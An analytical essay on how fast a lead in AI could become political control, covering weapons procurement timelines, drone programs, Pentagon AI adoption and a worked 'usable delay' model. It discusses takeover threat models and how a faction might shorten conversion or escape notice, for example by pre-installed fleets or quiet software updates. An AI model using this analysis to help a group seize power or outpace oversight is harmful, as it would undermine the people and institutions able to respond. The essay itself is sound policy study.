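# Deployment delays and physical limits on turning AI capability into political control

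## Why would a lead in AI not turn at once into political control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved so quickly that one government, company or faction might come to hold a system far better than anyone else's. To have political control, though, a group needs people to obey its orders and keep obeying them. People who make the argument from delay think that turning a lead in AI into political control takes a long time, because somebody must turn the AI into products, buy them, install them and teach organizations to use them, which gives rivals, courts and voters time to act. Opponents of the argument think that a large enough lead could bring political control within months.

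A capability is something an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. Conversion means turning a capability into power over people, territory, institutions or resources. Conversion time is how long it takes from the arrival of a capability until somebody gains control with it.

### The argument from delay and the claim against it

The strongest form of the argument does not assume that AI progress is slow. Even if a laboratory finished a model tomorrow that beat every human expert at engineering and planning, the model could affect the world only through machines, networks, budgets and people outside it. Assembling those takes several steps, and most steps have to wait for the one before. People can refuse to cooperate at many of these steps, and some of the work is hard to hide.

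The leader's advantage also shrinks during these delays. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay and now also a newsletter by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, makes this point. They argue that nobody can keep secrets when hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in private firms. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They think a lead of a few months matters little in "a game of decades". If turning capability into control takes years, a rival will have a comparable model before the leader has gained any control.

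Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the opposing view the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to take over AI research and widen the leader's gap over its rivals. They then expect the leader to use AI to design weapons and defences that nobody else has, to disable rivals easily, and to shut down rival AI programs by threat or by force. The leader would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. If AI research does widen the gap in this way, rivals won't catch up, and the argument from delay has to rest only on the time it takes to turn AI capability into political control.

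Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could matter as much as the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner makes this comparison in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and adds that if AI systems improve themselves fast enough, "mere months could be decisive".

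The comparison supports less than Aschenbrenner needs. The coalition had built its guided bombs and stealth aircraft, and trained its crews, before the war began. The war therefore shows what a lead does once an army has it in the field, but not how long it takes to get there from the laboratory. Aschenbrenner himself allows for "the many frictions that could slow things down". A shorter passage is a greater threat to the argument from delay. In it, he supposes that the first superintelligent systems might be enough "even before being broadly deployed", since they might shut down opposing militaries by hacking, or guide a limited drone swarm that threatens every opposing leader with death. Neither needs much of an industrial build-up, and hacking uses networks the victim already has.

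### From a model to a government

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a model that can direct several hundred small drones at once and, in a simulator, find and follow chosen people through a city. A faction wants to use the model to hold a capital city.

Before an AI model can be used in the field, engineers have to connect it to radios, cameras and flight controllers and make it work in rain, in crowds and under jamming. Many systems that do well in tests fail at this stage. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had used evidence that doctors already suspected the condition.

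The faction must then buy the system, which takes money, a contract and a willing seller. A law, a budget committee or a nervous supplier can block the purchase. Installation requires aircraft, batteries, charging stations, computers and secure radio links, and any that aren't in stock have to be made. Operators and repair crews need practice, and commanders have to learn to tell when the system is wrong.

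Even if all that succeeds, the faction has usable power only if the drones work when used against opponents who jam signals or move indoors. Political control is a further step, because drones over the capital do not make tax officials collect taxes, judges sign orders or garrisons in other cities obey. A general strike might also last longer than the faction can keep the drones flying. The steps can overlap, though, since a buyer who expects the model can order the drones a year before it exists.

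How long the last step takes depends on the kind of control the group wants. Coercive control rests on force or the threat of it. Economic control is command over things others need to live or produce, such as wages, energy or credit. Administrative control means running the offices that tax, license, pay pensions and pass on orders. Control of information covers what people can see and say, and what the rulers know about them.

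Aschenbrenner's picture of a dictator with superintelligence combines several kinds of control: robotic police, AI systems that check each citizen for dissent, and a ruling party able to enforce its own version of the truth. Each has different requirements. A censor who already runs the national messaging service may need only a software update, while a ruler who wants robotic police has to get robots built. Gaining one kind of control also doesn't guarantee the others. A group that can shut off the electricity by hacking has coercive leverage, the ability to make others comply by threatening or causing harm, but it still needs the pension office's cooperation to run a pension system.

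### "Normal technology" and its speed limits

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the chain in more general terms. They distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to modify one's environment, which depends on what access people give the system. They also separate four stages that most talk of "AI progress" treats as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text). Innovation is the development of products and applications. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use.

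Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divided diffusion into early adoption and a slower adaptation. He gave each stage its own yardstick and its own obstacles:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | The last stretch of product work; the gap between capability and reliability |
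| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

The evidence for these limits is largely historical. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on Paul David's study of factory electrification, which found that electricity barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. A more recent example is self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. Developers needed better driving to collect better data and better data to improve the driving, and safety limited how much they could scale up each round. AlphaZero, a program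 that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours.

This is good evidence that economic change would be slow, but weaker evidence that a seizure of power would be. David measured gains across an economy, which require thousands of firms to reorganize. A ruler may need to reorganize only one ministry or a few military units. Kapoor and Narayanan also set military AI aside for later work when they argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would not quickly change the world order.

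In May 2026 they limited the argument themselves in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Slow diffusion is their reason for expecting slow effects on jobs, but not for thinking society can handle misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For misuse they rely on the balance between attack and defence, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their history of the early internet includes a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, before defenders caught up. Applying the delay argument to cyberattacks therefore requires other support.

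Their later guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives the shortest version of the thesis, which is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A long causal chain connects development to deployment, and individuals, organizations and governments can intervene along it. In their view, policy should therefore concentrate on deployment and worry less about how fast capabilities grow. How this applies to political control depends heavily on what counts as deployment, which includes more than public releases that customers and regulators can see. A company that uses its own model internally has also deployed it, as has a security service that runs one on its own servers, and few outsiders would know about either.

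### Can AI shorten its own delays?

The main objection is that a capable enough AI may remove some of these limits itself. An AI that writes good software can build the product, and one that can do the operator's job removes the need to train an operator. An office staffed by AI agents has no old routines to unlearn. Amadori and colleagues report that supporters of the dominance doctrine also expect AI to ease shortages of computing power by speeding up chip design and production.

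*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan, gives the present-day example of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic that wrote about 90% of its own code. It compares AI with social media, search and the smartphone, which took off in years, rather than with electricity and the personal computer, which took decades. The critic concedes that Kapoor and Narayanan may be completely right about diffusion, but thinks slow adoption reflects institutions and reveals little about AI.

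If the delay comes from institutions, and political control depends on institutions, then a lead in AI would be slow to produce political control, however strange the technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar reply in the guide. Many limits on an AI system's power are external, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not upgrading it have become obvious. They admit in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively, with each generation building a better one.

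I doubt the reply covers every link equally.

Writing the software and training its operators are slow because skilled people are scarce, and AI can shorten both. More capable software does not speed up a budget vote or the construction of a factory, although a ruler who makes the rules can waive the vote.

The guide also contains an example that weakens its own argument. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, hardly any ChatGPT users chose them. Use of these models rose sharply when the company launched GPT-5, which picks the model automatically. OpenAI changed a default in a product people already had, without waiting for them to learn anything.

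### Usable delay

Slow conversion protects nobody unless others can act within the time it takes. Usable delay, B, puts the two together:

B = Tc − (Tn + Tr)

Tc is the time it takes to turn an AI lead into political control, Tn is the time others need to notice what is happening, and Tr is the time they then need to respond effectively. B is positive if Tc is longer than Tn and Tr combined, which means the response takes effect before the control does, and negative if the response comes too late.

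The drone faction can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. Conversion takes 36 months. Rivals notice after 12 months and need another 18 to pass a law, cut off supplies or build defences, so their response takes effect in month 30 and B is 6 months. The first column of figures below breaks down the 36 months. In the second, AI halves the work of building the product and training its users. In the third, the faction already controls a suitable drone fleet when the model arrives.

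| Months | All equipment new | AI halves product work and training | Equipment already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the product | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Purchase | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Installation | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Training users | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Turning usable power into control | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conversion time, Tc | 36 | 31 | 14 |
| Noticing and responding, Tn + Tr | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Usable delay, B | 6 | 1 | −16 |

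With these numbers, faster engineering removes most, but not all, of the margin. Buying equipment beforehand eliminates it, because the faction has control in month 14, 16 months before the response arrives. To respond by then, the others would have to notice and act within 14 months instead of 30.

The third column is probably also too optimistic about the defenders. A software update to an existing fleet gives auditors and foreign intelligence services much less to find than large orders and new charging stations do, so Tn would likely be longer than 12 months. Preparation can also help the defenders. If they have already agreed who may ground the fleet, and tested the means of doing it, Tr could fall from 18 months to days, and the outcome would then depend almost entirely on how soon they notice.

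## How long does it take to field a new weapon?

The drone faction in the earlier example spent 22 of its 36 months buying and installing equipment, but those figures were only illustrative. Real timelines vary widely. A major American weapon takes about 12 years on average to reach its first units, while Ukraine can test and approve a new drone in as little as two weeks. The strength of the argument from delay depends a good deal on which kind of weapon a group would need.

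### From requirement to doctrine

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) describes the history of the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that the US Navy wanted for scouting and targeting. Every American weapon begins with a requirement, a statement of what the forces need. The Navy received an urgent requirement for the Fire Scout in 2011. Ordinary weapons went through a notoriously slow joint review until the Pentagon abolished it. Steckler thinks abolishing the review could leave manufacturers less sure what to build.

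Congress must then approve the budget, and it can resist changes for years. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire its Global Hawk drone and spend the savings on one that copes better with jamming, but the appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked the move. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes how officials have to secure long-term funding before they know what the forces need. They then have a reason to commit the money quickly, in case another program gets it.

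The Navy moved quickly through the contract and prototype steps, awarding Northrop Grumman $262 million in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. Prototypes can take far longer. The Navy began its Orca underwater drone program in 2017 and received the first prototype in September 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*.

The Fire Scout slowed down in testing. US law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions, and the Navy did not clear the aircraft for operations until 2019. THAAD, a missile-defence system, began testing in 1995, but the Army did not field the first one until 2008, after years of failed tests that the manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. Production sometimes starts before testing ends. The Air Force decided in April 2026 to begin producing its T-7 training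 jet, although it does not expect to finish most developmental testing until April 2028.

Crews then have to learn to use the weapon. Army operators of larger drones need at least a year of training before they fly real missions. Even existing weapons take time to transfer. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months, and lost aircraft to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently.

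Doctrine, the agreed way of fighting with what a military has, often comes last. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on a new doctrine for fighting insurgents. The Navy fielded the Fire Scout on a limited scale, grounded it for months after accidents in 2020, and decided in 2024 to give it up, 13 years after the urgent request.

### An average of 12 years, and rising

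GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programs, which together will cost more than $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are major defense acquisition programs, a US legal category that generally covers projects the Pentagon expects to spend over $1 billion developing or over $4.5 billion buying. Another 23 use a faster acquisition route, and six have not formally begun.

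GAO found that a major program takes just over 12 years on average from its formal start to initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. That figure excludes any work a service does on the requirement before the formal start.

The average has risen quickly. A year earlier, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) put it at almost 12 years, up 18 months, which implies about ten and a half years in 2024. Some of the rise may come from programs entering and leaving the list each year.

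The 12-year figure is also partly a forecast. The 43 major programs that have reached initial capability took about 11 years on average, and another 17 with target dates are expected to take 149 months, a little over 12 years. GAO thinks the average will probably rise further, because it excludes six badly delayed programs that have no new date. The average also leaves out programs that never deliver. The Air Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

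### Why the five-year route often fails

The Pentagon's faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, allows five years to build a prototype or get a weapon into the field. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO examined entered it with immature technology. Some started at level 3 or 4 on GAO's nine-point maturity scale. GAO generally treats a technology as mature at level 7, once engineers have demonstrated it in realistic conditions. Five years is rarely enough to develop immature technology, though it may be enough to assemble parts that already work.

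The F-15EX fighter's critical technologies were at readiness level 7 or higher when it entered the fast route, and it reached full-rate production within five years. The project to replace the B-52 bomber's engines also started on the fast route but moved to the ordinary one, and its first capability is now expected 14 years after the project began. Under Pentagon policy, the fast route isn't for programs that are mainly developing technology, but the policy sets no minimum readiness level. GAO recommended setting one, and the Pentagon agreed.

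Programs could also shorten the wait by delivering a basic version first and adding the difficult parts later, but 14 of the 23 programs now on the route don't plan to do this. Moving quickly doesn't guarantee a useful product. The Army has made three attempts in eight years at augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, and ended up with nearly 10,000 that don't meet their needs and will go into storage.

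A new AI capability would usually start low on GAO's scale, and a military that put it straight into a five-year program would repeat the mistake GAO describes. It could avoid this by putting the model into equipment that already works, or into weapons so cheap that failures hardly matter.

### What adoption requires besides money

Steckler builds on two theories of why militaries differ in how quickly they adopt new technology. One is the adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, which holds that the speed of adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. A rich military can buy an expensive weapon that fits its existing units, but money helps much less when an innovation makes existing units, careers and habits obsolete.

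Applied to AI, the theory implies that cheap software and small drones will spread widely, and that the ability to reorganize will determine who uses them well. Large, old armies would reorganize slowly, while an insurgent movement or a young force with little to unlearn could do it quickly. This is a problem for the argument from delay, which relies heavily on large organizations being slow.

The US Army's experience with drones and helicopters fits the first half of that prediction. In Iraq in 2006 a brigade paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander reported that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later spent more than a decade using an ageing drone, the Shadow, to scout for helicopter pilots instead of building new units around drones. Some units deployed without their Shadows. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation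 battalion, partly for its commitment to pairing drones with helicopters. The Army gave up on the Shadow only in 2025.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues that a state gains a transformative military advantage by spreading a technology widely, not just by inventing it first. For military AI, this favours the country with the most engineers, suppliers and trained users, regardless of who owns the best model. A laboratory's lead of a few months would matter little, as Kapoor and Narayanan also argue.

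Ding's work supports the argument from delay more directly than Horowitz's. But both theories concern advantage between states over many years, and a faction that wants to hold one capital city doesn't need to transform an army.

### Eight barriers, and what a war would remove

Steckler, a GovAI researcher and former Army aviation officer, interviewed defense officials, manufacturers, academics and people with frontline experience in Ukraine. He sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones in the US military into eight groups and considers which would remain in a total war against an equal such as China.

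| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30% worse on small onboard processors than in the laboratory | Money and talent help; the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Gives way after a slow start |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of one small drone | Speed up |
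| Political obstacles | Congress blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | US drone makers need Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises; missing components stay missing |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout needed six years of development and testing after its first flight | Speeds up, but some minimum of reliability remains |
| Integration | Units must share out airspace and radio frequencies, and train operators | Remains difficult |
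| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Eases, but commanders still approve the use of force |

The industrial barrier is probably the hardest to overcome. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons. American workers also earn about ten times as much as comparable workers in Ukraine. Congress can approve funding in a week, but building a battery industry takes longer. Makers of unmanned ships also compete with AI data centers for engines, since the same Caterpillar production lines supply both.

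Integrating new weapons is hard because people have to work through problems of practice and coordination in the field. Human air traffic controllers cannot keep thousands of drones, helicopters and artillery shells apart with their current methods. In Ukraine, units on the same side accidentally jam each other's drones.

Steckler concludes that what a military has built and trained with before a war matters far more than what it improvises once the war begins. He notes that the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War and still lost more B-29 bombers to engine trouble than to enemy fire. His classification of the barriers is a judgement about a hypothetical war, though it draws on real cases.

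A ruler who wants more power at home can suspend by decree the political and bureaucratic barriers to fielding a weapon, even without a war. The argument from delay is strongest when it rests on the need for factories, components and trained operators, which a decree cannot produce.

### Seven million drones a year

Under the pressure of war, Ukraine and Russia each plan to produce 7 million drones in 2026, or roughly 19,000 a day, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow* (2026). Steckler reports that Ukraine uses about 9,000 a day.

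Development is just as fast. Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in two weeks. It can skip much of the testing because the drones are cheap. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. When jamming began to cut the radio link between pilot and drone, units started flying drones on fiber-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone. A 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remained imprecise.

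This speed depends on conditions that already existed. Both countries buy cheap Chinese components in bulk, and neither has to pay American wages. Even so, Ukraine reached this scale only after years of work and an invasion, and senior Ukrainian officers at first resisted the small piloted drones that now dominate the front.

The drones that Ukraine and Russia are mass-producing are also simpler than those in the faction example, because nearly all of them have a human pilot. Ukraine trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025, and soldiers say a new pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. In January 2026 The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate among themselves, "overstated". Neither country has gained control of the other, despite the millions of drones.

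### Replicator and Drone Dominance

The Pentagon has tried twice to buy small drones in large numbers. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator and promised several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, the program had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

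Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The program had no budget of its own, so it relied on money from the armed services and had to use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Units then received drones without guidance on how to fight with them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began the second attempt, Drone Dominance, with a memorandum in July 2025. The program has $1.1 billion to spend over two years. In a series of test rounds called the Gauntlets, military operators fly and score companies' drones, and the Pentagon places larger orders with companies that score higher. Under the plan described in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025), orders would rise from 30,000 drones in the first round to 150,000 in the last, and the price per drone would fall from $5,000 to $2,300.

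The Pentagon bought the drones quickly, but delivery was slower. It issued its request in December 2025, held the first Gauntlet in February, and was ready to place orders in early March. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that a program official then promised 30,000 drones within five months. Around the end of that period, only three companies had delivered their full orders, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Neros, a California startup that had specialized in mass production before the contest began, finished first, with 2,400 drones in early July.

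The drones improved a great deal within half a year. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% flew 10 kilometers. In the second, in August 2026, all 11 models in the long-range test reached 15 kilometers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second round's winners. Neros received an order for 14,000, nearly six times the size of its first (Military Times, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*).

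The overall target has shrunk, however, from the 340,000 drones originally requested. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told the Senate the goal was more than 200,000 by January 2028 (West 2026). Ukraine plans to build that many in about ten days. The program also relies on Ukrainian designs. A Ukrainian drone won the first Gauntlet, and the Pentagon postponed a round for bomber drones to November 2026 because export controls and visa delays were holding up Ukrainian competitors.

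The fastest American case is LUCAS, a long-range attack drone. The small Arizona company SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, announced a squadron of the drones that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025). SpektreWorks had copied Iran's Shahed-136, which Iran and Russia had already used in large numbers, so the technology was mature, in GAO's terms, from the first day. Numbers remain modest. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that the Pentagon sent Central Command just over 1,300 one-way attack drones in 2026.

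### How far the 12-year average applies

The 12-year average is a poor guide to cheap drones because it comes from projects with budgets in the billions, mostly ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, which have to last for decades and protect any crew. A one-way drone only has to work once, soldiers can test it by using it, and a bad batch costs thousands of dollars, far less than a ship. Drone Dominance took 12 months from Hegseth's memorandum to the first completed order, and LUCAS took about half a year from contract to deployment.

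The average is still a reasonable guide to large autonomous aircraft and warships, and to anything that depends on technology that doesn't work yet. Autonomous swarms of small drones fall in between. Small drones are quick to buy but can't yet carry enough computing power for autonomy, while bigger aircraft can carry the necessary processors and sensors but take longer to buy and test. Steckler expects the next few years to bring many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous ones. A breakthrough in small, efficient AI models could close that gap, and the drones to put them in would already exist.

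If the faction in the earlier example bought and installed its drones in 12 months, the time Drone Dominance took, its conversion time would fall from 36 months to 26. Its rivals need 30 months to respond, so they would be four months too late. If the weapon instead took the average 12 years to field, they would have more than nine years to spare.

A faction may need more than twelve months. Neros already had a factory and a product, and the US government was openly its customer. A group buying in secret couldn't hold a public contest among suppliers and would have trouble explaining an order for thousands of armed drones, though a defense ministry could place the order with little explanation.

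## How much faster do armed forces adopt AI software?

Armed forces can adopt commercial AI faster than new aircraft, partly because software doesn't have to be manufactured. The Fire Scout helicopter took eight years to go from the Navy's urgent request to clearance for operations, largely because engineers had to build it and then prove in the field that it worked. With commercial AI, the supplier has already paid for development, copies cost almost nothing, and soldiers can open the program on computers they already have. The Pentagon can also buy from several suppliers instead of choosing one in advance. In mid-2025 it signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as Sullivan (2026) describes in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*.

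Even software takes several steps to deploy. A security office has to authorize each program to run on each network, engineers have to connect it to military data, and people have to learn when to trust it. The Pentagon also can't train a model on secret data in a commercial data center. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called secure computing power one of the department's biggest challenges (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

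The history of one model gives a rough idea of how long this takes. The data company Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and American forces reportedly used Claude in Iran in February 2026. The work in between therefore took 15 months at most. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic that winter, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that he couldn't easily turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. The remark appears in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

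### Orders to remove the remaining steps

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, in a memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and named seven lead projects.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
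| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from campaign planning to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for all three million civilian and military staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

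Each project has one accountable leader, reports monthly, and had six months to show a first result with real users. The strategy's general rules probably matter more than the projects. The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and this will be a main criterion in future purchases. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The memorandum lists problems with security authorizations, testing, contracting and hiring among the "blockers" to eliminate.

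Much of the paperwork comes from the Pentagon's own rules, so the board can cut a good deal of it, but it can't waive an act of Congress. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for program managers by Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, considers the 30-day rule alongside the binding provisions of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The board also can't supply secure data centers. Mazol said in September that Congress was still considering funding for AI Arsenal, a program to build them.

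Trump backed the policy with a presidential memorandum on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the military and the intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". It gave officials 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and draw up a plan for computing power, and 120 days to change procurement so that models from several suppliers could be adopted quickly. The stated aim of the procurement change is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Five months after Hegseth's 30-day rule, the White House evidently thought that soldiers still had older models than ordinary customers.

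The memorandum also weakens a check from outside the government. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. In the drone faction example, a nervous supplier could block the purchase, but under these terms it would have much less power to stop a use it disliked after the sale. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and censorship, and it makes commanders responsible for obeying that ban.

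### What the user numbers measure

In May 2026 Michael said that the number of AI users at the Pentagon had grown nearly nineteenfold in a year, from about 80,000 to 1.5 million. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports the figure without defining "user", so the count might include everyone who has ever logged in. GenAI.mil, a platform offering chatbots and AI agents, had passed 1.3 million users about half a year after its launch, so most of the 1.5 million probably use AI to search, summarize and draft, much as office workers elsewhere do.

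AI software has spread through armed forces faster than any major weapon ever has, but the comparison is rough because counts of users include both people who ask a chatbot to shorten a memo and officers who pick bombing targets with AI.

User numbers for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, give a narrower measure. The system reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025, and Mazol counted about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September 2026. By these figures, the number of users doubled about every seven months. Palantir has claimed a doubling every six months.

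Measures of activity also rose when the Iran war began. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of Maven grew 89% from one month to the next. It also reports that daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, peaked at about 20 billion. A heavy user of a commercial chatbot might use 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak would equal the use of about 80,000 such people. Some of this activity may come from automated agents reading reports that no human opened, and the Pentagon declined to give examples of what the activity produced in the war.

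### Maven took five years to become useful

Project Maven shows how long military software can take when nobody has built it yet. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved the project, which would use AI to search the video, and wanted it in the field by the end of the year. The team met his deadline in Somalia. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it.

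A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, although more than half of its detections were wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

Google, an early partner, decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after employees protested, and Palantir's software gradually became the main platform. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. The breakthrough came in Ukraine in 2022, when the corps used Maven to send Ukrainian forces the locations of possible Russian targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

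Maven therefore reached the field in eight months but took five years to become clearly useful. During that time the algorithms improved, engineers connected more sources of data, and one Army corps practised with the system for two years. Formal acquisition came last, whereas an aircraft program has to go through that stage years before anyone can fly the aircraft. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, an approved program with its own place in the budget. The Iran war was then nine days old, and Maven was already in heavy use.

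### From ten times faster to fifty

Maven combines many sources of intelligence (179 in the Middle East command in 2024) on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite pictures and live drone video. After an operator checks a marked target, the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems. Palantir later added language models that answer questions in plain English, summarize reports and suggest courses of action.

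An anonymous official at the agency that ran part of Maven told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. At those rates, a staff that could process 100 targets a day would process 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with a language model as well. Both multipliers come from this one source, and nobody has published a test of them.

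There is better evidence that AI software reduces the number of people needed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that served the invasion of Iraq. No enemy was trying to deceive the sensors in these exercises. Even so, a staff cut of this size matters for political control, because a group that needs 20 willing officers has far fewer people to persuade, and far fewer who might refuse or leak.

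### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

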